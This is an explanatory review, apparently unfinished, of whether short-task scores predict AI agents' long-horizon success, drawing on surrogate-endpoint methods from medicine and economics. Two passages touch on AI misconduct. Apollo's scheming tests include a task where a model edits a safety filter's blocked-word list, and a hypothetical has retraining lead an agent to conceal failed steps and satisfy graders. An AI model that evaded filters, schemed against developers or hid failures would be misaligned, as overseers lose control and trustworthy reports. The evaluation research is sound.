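Sinha and colleagues found that models' accuracy on each turn fell as a run went on. To test whether the cause was the length of the conversation or the mistakes building up in it, they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and some with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn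 100 when the history was error-free, but they remained vulnerable to their own errors.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, behaved differently. Qwen3 models in this mode were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant across steps, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of them and Gemini on 99.8%, so a difference of about 0.2 percentage points produced an 18-fold gap in the number of words.

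These results are good evidence that independence can fail, and that a change in how models work can remove one cause of the failure. They are weaker evidence of how often it fails in real work, because adding numbers leaves no room for choosing a different plan, and the scoring gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and then fixes it. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated web shopping.

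In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so an easy task doesn't count as long just because an agent takes 50 actions on it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions.

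For operating systems and databases, the researchers mostly inserted extra steps that an agent could not skip, such as checking a file's permissions. For websites and robots, they joined separate tasks, which also forces the agent to keep track of several goals. They collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models.

In all four areas, success held up or declined gently over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply until the agents nearly always failed. The drop came very early for websites and robots and later for operating systems and databases. If the chance of failure were the same for each subtask, the biggest losses in percentage points would come at the start. That chance seems to rise as these tasks grow, although part of the steepness could come from measuring length by the number of added subtasks, since some need more actions than others.

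An AI judge then sorted the failed runs into seven types. Four types, which concern what happens during the run, made up 72.5% of the failures: trouble with the environment, misread instructions, bad planning, and earlier errors that spread. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information that no longer fitted in the agent's memory, and catastrophic forgetting, the researchers' term for ignoring an instruction that the agent can still see. For example, one agent filtered a shop's listings for new goods, browsed for a long time, and then put a refurbished item in the basket.

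Wang and colleagues argue that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Their main breakdown groups failures by area rather than task length, so it only weakly supports this claim. The classification of failures is also less reliable than it looks. The judge agreed well with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but on only 40 runs, and two human experts agreed with each other less well, at 0.61.

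### Inside and outside the measured range

The choice of two-parameter curve hardly matters over most of the range METR has measured. The table below uses a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours. The Weibull column uses k = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical, and the logistic curve has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull.

| Human time of task | Half-life | Weibull | Logistic |
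|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 97% | 98% |
| 36 minutes | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 160 hours | about one in a trillion | 0.2% | 6% |

Between one minute and four hours, the Weibull and logistic columns differ by at most about a percentage point. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven of the models he compared and the logistic for another seven. Barry found that the two predicted success about equally well on families of tasks he had left out of the fit. An evaluator can therefore use an agent's results on one-hour and four-hour tasks to estimate with some confidence how often it will pass two-hour tasks, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones. These estimates are safest when the success rate is between about 20% and 80%.

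At very high success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic curve, and he sees no way to choose between them from the data.

At 160 hours, about a month's work, the logistic prediction is 35 times the Weibull one. The suite used for these fits has no task over 30 hours, so its results can't show which is closer. Both could be wrong, because some causes of failure start only beyond a certain length. For example, an agent can't lose early information from its context window until the window is full. Better recovery or memory could equally make an agent more reliable on long tasks than either curve predicts. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. In the HORIZON experiments, an evaluator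 who had stopped after the first few extensions would have predicted a gentle decline at lengths where the agents almost always failed.

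## Precursor skills, milestones and cheap statistics as predictors

An evaluator who doesn't trust extrapolation from short tasks can look for other kinds of proxy, such as a skill that long tasks seem to need, the progress an agent makes before it fails, or a statistic computed while a model reads someone else's solution.

### Testing a precursor skill

Brown and colleagues hypothesized that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability before it can handle long tasks on its own. Realistic long tasks are expensive to build and mix many skills, so the researchers wrote programs that generate simple tests of these precursors. One test takes an agent only about 10 steps, yet its scores correlated strongly with scores on many other evaluations, which can take hundreds of steps. The adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations of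 more than 0.8.

The researchers describe their predictions of SWE-bench scores as correct, but the large error bars make that less impressive. If a method predicted 40% give or take 25 points, any result from 15% to 65% would count as correct. The researchers hope that testing more models on more generated tests will narrow the error bars.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a much less encouraging case. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wanted early warning of scheming, in which a model works against its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal. In May 2024 it built tests of two skills that it thought scheming requires: reasoning about oneself and reasoning about what other people know. In one test, a model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocked, which required noticing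 the filter and editing its list of forbidden words. Seven months later, Apollo released direct tests of scheming.

Apollo ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test. The easy precursor tests, which came with hints, were somewhat useful predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. The hard tests usually depended on a single odd insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models often scored zero on them, so a developer would have been wrong to take those zeros as reassurance. Apollo calls the analysis less rigorous than a published paper. Its scheming tests also partly measured a model's tendency to scheme, which a test of skill could hardly predict. Apollo advises testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible.

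### Statistics from an expert's solution

On a hard benchmark, weak models may all score close to zero, so the benchmark can't rank them. But a model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when shown them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used these probabilities to rank models without having them solve any problems.

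They give the model an expert's written solution and take a measurement at each token, such as whether the expert's next token was the model's top guess, or how widely the model spread its probabilities. Each proxy is a weighted average of these measurements:

Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the measurement at token t and wₜ is the weight given to that token. One weighting makes rare tokens count more, since almost any model can guess a common word like "the". Ten kinds of measurement and eight weightings give 80 proxies from a single pass over the solution.

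The researchers tested 18 reasoning models on six benchmarks covering maths, science, professional knowledge and programming. The "experts" were three strong AI models, and the researchers kept their solutions even when the final answer was wrong. In each round they fitted a formula on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The formula's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The usual alternative that takes little compute, a model's average prediction error on ordinary web text (its loss), had a correlation of only 0.36. The best single proxy reached 0.54, so much of the improvement came from combining several proxies.

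Each round fitted the formula on a random 60% of the models and then scored its ranking of all 18 on these new benchmarks, so many of the ranked models had already been used for fitting. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works on a new benchmark than that it works on new models.

Patel and colleagues also tried to forecast how a model would improve during training. They took saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, their proxy's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from the amount of training. But the proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the prediction from the amount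 of training was almost exact.

All of these forecasts come from one training run. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* offers a simpler, two-parameter formula that predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, supported by experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters. The formula requires a fixed ratio of training text to model size, but that ratio rises throughout a single run, so the two results don't directly conflict.

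The 18-fold range is in training, not task length, and Patel and colleagues haven't tested their method on agents. In *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) argues that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to get than a full test environment, which would be an advantage for month-long tasks. But Sinha and colleagues found that many models get worse when they continue from their own mistakes, and a model that reads along with an expert only continues from the expert's work.

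### Partial progress in place of completion

Milestone scoring keeps the long task but gives credit for parts of it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs in desktop applications and web services, has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Its designers consider pass/fail scoring too coarse, because an agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that does almost everything and misses a final verification step. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a method for improving agents, reports both kinds of score on this benchmark:

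Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

N is the number of tasks, and sᵢ is the agent's score on task i, from 0 to 1.

The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose every task has 27 checkpoints of equal value. Agent A passes 26 of them on every task, while agent B passes all 27 on half the tasks and 9 on the rest. A scores 96 on Partial and 0 on Binary, while B scores 67 and 50. A company that needs finished work should choose B. But if A always fails because it doesn't save the file, one small fix could raise both its scores to nearly 100, so its partial score may better indicate what it will soon be able to do.

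The timing of the checks also affects what a benchmark can measure. *OSWorld 2.0* checks only the final state of the computer, which lets agents take different routes but gives no credit for work that an agent finished and later ruined. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of command-line jobs, recommends repeated checkpoints because they show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost.

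The rankings of real agents also depend on the choice of score. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They scored both the final results and how the agents worked, including "feedback control", which measures how well an agent holds on to its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse. LongCat-2.0 came sixth on final results but first on feedback control. An agent can do well on feedback control without achieving much, because it is compared with its own earlier best. Even the ranking on final results depended on how the researchers summarised them. GLM-5.2 had a higher average over three runs than GPT-5.5 but a lower best-of-three score.

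A milestone can also stop predicting completion when a new model arrives. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task in which an agent must find a piece of information, carry out several other steps, and then use what it found. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. Checkpoints showed that many runs never found the information, although the failures had looked like a memory problem. Runs that did find it usually succeeded. A hint about how to reach the right services raised the share of runs that found the information to 95.4%, from 65.5% with an unhelpful message of the same length. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success.

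### Why high correlations can mislead

A correlation calculated from a few models is very uncertain. If the 0.95 for the adaptability test came from ten models, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. With five models, it would run from 0.42 to almost 1. The highest correlation among several tests is also likely to be partly due to luck. This problem is potentially much worse for *PACE*, in which Song and colleagues chose 100 questions from about 60,000 using only 13 models at a time. With so many candidates, some were bound to match the target by chance, so they tested each selection on a fourteenth model that they hadn't used to make it.

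Even a precisely estimated correlation may reflect only general ability. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is why measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks into one score. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A test of "persistence" could therefore predict SWE-bench scores very well without measuring persistence.

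*PACE* selected 100 questions to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, and 65 of them test image understanding, even though the benchmark's tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models best, whereas most models could already handle the direct coding questions. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, but the rank correlation was only 0.67, the lowest of the four targets. This suggests that the models' scores were close enough for small errors to change their ranking.

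General capability may also explain most of the correlation between Apollo's precursor and scheming tests. Precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with an index of general capability, and scheming scores at 0.412. If general capability were the only link between the two sets of scores, they would correlate at about 0.34, and precursor scores would explain only 11% of the variation in scheming scores. A proxy that works only through general capability fails on the models an evaluator most needs to identify, such as one that is excellent at most tasks but stops halfway through long ones.

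Two measures can also correlate highly because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. The table shows twelve invented models, four from each of three years. Each cell gives a model's score on an adaptability test, followed by the percentage of long projects it finishes.

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 30 / 20 |
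| 2025 | 45 / 35 | 45 / 45 | 55 / 35 | 55 / 45 |
| 2026 | 70 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 70 |

The correlation is 0.94 across all twelve models but exactly zero within any one year. In 2026, for example, models that score 80 on the test and models that score 70 both finish 65% of projects on average, so the test wouldn't help a customer choose between that year's models. Among pairs in which one model finishes more projects, picking the model with the higher test score, and tossing a coin when scores are tied, is right 90% of the time. Picking the newer model, and tossing a coin when both are from the same year, is also right 90% of the time.

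Forecasters can use this pattern deliberately. Apollo Research compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores, four of which first estimate a general capability and then convert it into a score on a particular benchmark. In a trial on 38 existing models, the best method estimated that capability from release date alone, so a precursor test is worth running only if it predicts better than release date does.

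### Predicting models outside the fit

An evaluator can check a proxy by choosing the test and fitting the formula on older models, freezing both, and then predicting results for models released later. The evaluator should also predict those results from release date alone and from a general capability score alone. If the proxy is no more accurate than these, it adds nothing. The proxy should also rank models correctly within a single generation, where release date is little help. These checks are still less demanding than the formal criteria for surrogates in medicine and economics.

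*PACE* partly passes this test, because its 14 models came out within about a year of each other and release dates can therefore explain less of its success. But leaving out one model at a time keeps close relatives in the fit, such as Claude Opus 4.5 when the method predicts Opus 4.6, and uses newer models to predict older ones. Song and colleagues accept that errors may grow for models unlike those they used, and recommend refitting regularly. Patel and colleagues did hold out a later period in the OLMo forecasts, but it covered only later versions of the same model.

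Shao and colleagues came closer to testing a prediction fixed in advance on a new generation of models. Before running Gemini 3.7 Flash, they committed to the same task, hints, checkpoints and statistical test they had used in their study of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The milestone that had predicted success for the older model no longer predicted it reliably, though they tested only one newer model on one task.

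## What makes a proxy valid: conditions from medicine and economics

The milestone Shao and colleagues tested stopped predicting success when the model changed. Medical researchers had the same problem decades earlier, when proxies that worked for one drug failed for another, sometimes with fatal results.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

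According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave candidates a drug openly, then randomly assigned only the responders to receive either a drug or a placebo. The investigators therefore knew that the drugs improved the proxy in these patients, but not how the drugs affected deaths.

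The investigators stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The medical review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs should have prevented, were 3.6 times as likely. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

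The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. That would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not why more patients died. The drugs must also have done harm that no one could detect by counting extra beats.

The flecainide review argues that doctors later made a different mistake by applying CAST's results to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study. Evidence from one group of patients can make a drug look better or worse than it is for another group.

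### Prentice's criterion

What would a proxy need in order to avoid this kind of failure? Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict answer. He reserved the word "surrogate" for an early outcome that provides a valid test of whether the treatments differ at all in their effect on the target. Let W be the treatment, S the proxy and Y the target. His main condition is:

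λ(t | S, W) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the target event, such as death, occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it, and the vertical bar means "given". Once a doctor knows the history of a patient's proxy, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, gave a simpler version for a target that either happens or doesn't:

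P(Y = 1 | S, W) = P(Y = 1 | S)

If this holds, the chance of the event in each treatment group is:

P(Y = 1 | W) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s) · P(S = s | W)

The sum runs over all values s of the proxy. The treatment appears only in the last term, so a treatment that doesn't change the proxy can't change the target. Prentice also requires that the proxy predict the target, and that a treatment's effects on the proxy not cancel out in the average risk. If the criterion had held in CAST, fewer extra beats should have meant fewer deaths.

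The criterion is hard to satisfy even for a sensible proxy. Prentice considers judging screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer, because deaths take much longer to accumulate. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition therefore makes the second requirement harder to meet.

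A proxy is also valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. A cholesterol drug could prevent heart attacks without changing blood pressure.

Prentice's criterion concerns whether an effect exists, not its size. He chose this weaker link because researchers could apply it more easily. However, Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes/no outcomes. Checking the conditions also requires data on the target outcome, so researchers can't validate a proxy for a new drug without the wait they hoped to avoid. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls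 the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

### How much of the effect does the proxy explain?

Few proxies capture all of a treatment's effect, so Freedman and his co-authors proposed measuring how much they capture:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the proxy) / (total effect)

If the treatment effect vanishes once researchers adjust for the proxy, the proportion is 1. If adjusting makes no difference, it is 0.

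Freedman and colleagues used a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men to estimate how much of the drug's effect on heart disease was explained by cholesterol levels. Over an average of 7.4 years, about 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. The drug's effect on the log-odds was −0.261, which shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial. Cholesterol therefore explained about half the effect, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, which Freedman and colleagues call too wide to be useful.

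The total effect in that trial was only about twice its standard error. By their calculations, even if a proxy explained the whole effect, researchers would have at most a 39% chance of concluding at that ratio that it explained more than half. When the effect is four standard errors, that chance rises to up to 92%, but the chance of concluding that the proxy explains more than three-quarters is still only about 25%.

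The name is also misleading. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes that the "proportion" can exceed 1, which happens when adjusting for the proxy reverses the direction of the treatment effect. It can also be negative, which happens when the proxy predicts an effect in the wrong direction.

### The surrogate paradox

In statistics, the surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a proxy that is positively related to the target, yet makes the target worse. Suppose a coding agent finishes 40 of every 100 long projects. Its developer retrains it, and it passes more short tests. That improvement alone would lead it to finish 5 more projects. But the retraining also makes the agent more likely to conceal a failed step, which leads it to finish 8 fewer, so it now finishes 37.

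| Effect of retraining | Finished projects per 100 |
|---|---|
| Through better performance on short tasks | +5 |
| Through concealed failures | −8 |
| Total | −3 |

An evaluator who looked only at the short tests would predict 45 finished projects. The proportion explained is 1 − (−8/−3), or about −167%. More retraining of the same kind could improve the proxy further while making the target worse. If both effects doubled, the evaluator would predict a gain of 10 projects, but the agent would finish 6 fewer.

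A high correlation doesn't rule this out. The projects where the retrained agent passes more tests along the way may still be more likely to succeed than its other projects. The developer needs to know the effect of the retraining, which a correlation across projects doesn't measure.

The paradox can also occur without a separate harmful pathway, if a treatment raises the proxy in people who benefit little from the increase and lowers it in people who lose a lot from the decrease. Suppose an app update raises weekly use by one hour for each of 90 casual users, for whom an hour is worth 0.1 points of later benefit. It lowers weekly use by two hours for each of 10 users who depend on the app, for whom an hour is worth one point. Average use rises by 0.7 hours, but total benefit falls by 11 points. Researchers could catch this by analysing the two groups separately. Separate analysis wouldn't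 help with the concealed failures, because the evaluator would also have to measure concealment.

### Comparing effects across trials

Another approach is to check, across many treatments, whether those with larger effects on the proxy also had larger effects on the target. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, extended earlier methods in this direction. One of their measures, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on the target divided by its effect on the proxy. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and prevents 5 strokes per thousand people, its relative effect is 0.5 strokes per thousand people for each point. But a single trial can't show whether a drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 points would prevent 2 strokes per thousand people.

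With several trials, researchers can fit a line:

βᵢ = c + d·αᵢ

For trial i, αᵢ is the effect on the proxy and βᵢ is the effect on the target. The trial-level association, usually written R², is the share of the variation in β explained by the line β = c + dα. If past trials lie close to a line with c = 0 and d = 0.5, a new drug that lowers blood pressure by 7 points should prevent about 3.5 strokes per thousand. A drug with harmful side effects would fall well below the line, so a line fitted to trials can reveal harm that a correlation among patients would miss.

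Researchers also measure the individual-level association, which is how well a patient's proxy predicts the same patient's outcome after adjusting for treatment. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues) reports both measures for schizophrenia, using data from five trials. The two measures can disagree. For example, extra heartbeats can identify patients at high risk even if suppressing the extra beats does not lower the risk.

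Trial-level association is the better guide to a new treatment, but it is expensive to estimate because each data point is a finished trial with both outcomes measured. Using it to make predictions also requires assuming that the new treatment resembles the old ones. A line fitted only to drugs that relax blood vessels gives little reason to trust the prediction for a drug that works through the kidneys.

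### The surrogate index

Economists often have only one experiment and no time to wait for its long-term results, but they may have old records that follow other people for years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine the experiment with such records.

The experiment records each person's treatment W, early outcomes S and background characteristics X. The older records contain S, X and the long-term outcome Y, but not the treatment. The researchers proceed as follows:

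1. In the older records, they estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given early outcomes and background. This prediction, m(S, X), is the surrogate index.
2. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. They compare its average in the treated and untreated groups. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a school district tests smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. In the experiment, maths scores rise by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

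The method depends on three conditions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to several early outcomes together, among people with the same background characteristics. Comparability means that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both samples.

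The derivation shows where each condition comes in. For people in the experiment who received treatment w, the average long-term outcome is:

E[Y | W = w] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = w] | W = w ]

This is always true, because the overall average is an average of the averages within groups that share the same S and X. Surrogacy allows the researchers to drop the treatment from the inner average:

E[Y | W = w] = E[ E[Y | S, X] | W = w ]

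They still can't calculate the inner average, because nobody has observed Y in the experiment. Comparability lets them take it from the older records:

E[Y | W = w] = E[ m(S, X) | W = w ]

With random assignment, the difference between the treated and untreated averages is the effect of the treatment.

Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, because a treatment can work through several channels. In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, records from informative adverts show that people who click are more likely to buy. A new clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce the error. Athey and colleagues expect the same approach to help when schools teach to a test, which raises scores without improving what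 pupils achieve later.

A hidden cause of both the surrogate and the target can break surrogacy, even when the treatment affects the target only through the surrogate. For example, motivated people may find work early and keep it for years. If a programme gets less motivated people into early jobs, the index will wrongly predict that they will keep working as long as motivated people do. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for hidden causes of this kind.

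Researchers can't test the three conditions with only the two samples, because the conditions place no restrictions on the data in those samples. Athey and colleagues also prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with a long-term effect of any size, however large the samples are.

### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. GAIN was a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California, and researchers followed its participants for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part and a control group of 1,040 did not. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

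The economists set aside Riverside's long-term results and built an index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
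|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true result. The programme's effect faded, and the index allowed for this because early employment also faded in the other counties. But the index was far too low after one quarter, so its accuracy depends heavily on how long researchers wait. With all 36 quarters, it should have reproduced the true result of 6.4 exactly but gave 5.8, so the close match at six quarters may be partly luck.

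The test is also easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. An effect of 11.7 points over 6 of the 36 quarters contributes about 2 of the average's 6.4 points. The index had to predict only the other 4.4 or so, and its prediction of about 4.1 is still a good result.

Because the economists had the full data, they could also test the conditions. Once six quarters of outcomes were accounted for, treatment had almost no remaining connection with long-term employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same background and early outcomes, a difference three times its standard error. A constant gap like this doesn't bias the estimated treatment effect, because it makes the index's predictions too high by the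 same amount for the treated and untreated groups, and the error cancels out. Comparability matters more when early employment predicts a larger increase in long-term employment in one place than in another.

This estimate depends heavily on the conditions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. The economists suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several programmes, so that evidence from other programmes can support the conditions.

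### Two hundred tests at Netflix

The GAIN check covered one programme and predicted the results of only one county. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked the method on a much larger scale, using 200 tests at the streaming company Netflix. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. Netflix's tests compared 1,098 versions of the algorithms that personalise what members see. The researchers used 14 days of data to predict each version's average effect over 63 days.

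Their early outcomes were daily values of the target itself. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on how companies handle long-run effects, calls the simplest proxy of this type an "autosurrogate". The index and the direct 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the direct measurements showed no significant effect, so declaring every version ineffective without looking at any data would have matched them about 79% of the time.

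The results for product launches are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% had a significantly positive effect over 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions with a significantly positive 63-day effect, and none with a significantly negative one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to match the total gains from two-month tests, which could be worthwhile since each test takes less than a quarter of the time.

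As in GAIN, the target includes the proxy, and 14 of the 63 days count toward both. Two months is also not very long. All the tests concerned one kind of change to one product, which makes comparability much easier. Netflix appears to take this limit seriously. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes choosing 123 past tests for a later proxy because they resembled the future tests that the proxy would inform.

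*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows why it helps to convert early results into a long-term prediction, called a surrogate index. From the second month on, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing which customers to target by revenue in the first one to six months, however, did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

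### What this means for AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, a treatment is whatever makes one system different from another, such as more training data, a new training method or a new harness. The other terms translate roughly as follows.

| Medicine or economics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient or participant | A project, or a person using the system |
| Treatment | Replacing the old model with a new one |
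| Early outcome | Score on short tasks, or results after a week |
| Long-term outcome | Projects finished after months |
| Drug class | A way of training models |
| One trial | One comparison of two models on both proxy and target |

Unconfoundedness is easy to achieve on a benchmark, because every model attempts the same tasks, but it is harder to achieve in real work. If a company's best engineers adopt a new model first, their projects will probably go well whatever the model contributes. Assigning projects to models at random would solve this.

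Surrogacy means that two models with the same proxy score should do equally well on the target, however their developers trained them. Single-step scores may not meet this condition. Sinha and colleagues found that many models became less accurate because of their own earlier mistakes, but Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not. Two models with the same single-step accuracy could therefore perform very differently over a long run.

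A new training method resembles a new drug class, because a proxy that worked for earlier ones may not work for it. Suppose that for several generations developers improve models mainly by making them larger, and scores on short coding tasks rise together with the share of long projects the models finish. A developer then starts to train models directly on short tasks that a program can grade. Some of what a model learns this way may be useful in any project, and some may only help it satisfy the grading program. The old relation can't show how much of the higher score comes from each, just as trials of blood-pressure drugs can't show what a cholesterol drug does. Short-task scores could also understate progress on long projects if a new method improves memory or recovery from mistakes, which short tasks barely measure.

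A proxy can remain valid when a new method is introduced. Freedman and colleagues accept that a surrogate validated for one treatment may also be valid for others that act through the same pathway. Biology gives some idea of a drug's pathway. AI evaluators usually have less evidence about the pathway, especially when developers don't publish their training methods. Results can also stop being comparable when the models stay the same but the tasks or users change, or when the benchmark comes to measure something different.

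The shortage of trials may be the hardest problem to fix. If researchers measure both proxy and target for five successive generations of a model, they have only four comparisons between consecutive generations. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.63 for ten points. The four comparisons also aren't independent, since an error in measuring one of the middle generations affects two of them. Testing each model on a thousand projects would make each comparison more precise but wouldn't increase the number of comparisons.

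Counting every available model overstates the sample size, because several versions from one developer may share most of their training, like several hospitals testing the same drug. Developers could create more distinct comparisons by training pairs of small models that differ in a single step, then running both on long projects. The problem of comparability would remain, because they would have to assume that the relation between the proxy and the long-horizon property in small models also holds in large ones.

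A check that takes less work is to find two models with nearly equal proxy scores but different training methods, and give both the same long projects. If one finishes far more of them, the proxy isn't valid for comparing those methods. If they finish about the same number, the result supports the proxy for only that pair, and a small sample of projects could easily miss a real difference.

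## AI proxies checked against the outcomes they stand for

In March 2026 METR published results for two models with nearly equal proxy scores and different training. On 95 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 61 solutions that passed the automated tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 63. But when METR showed the solutions to people who maintain the software, they found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

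Checks like this are still rare. Most concern software, where both the proxy and something close to the target are fairly easy to observe.

### Code that passes its tests

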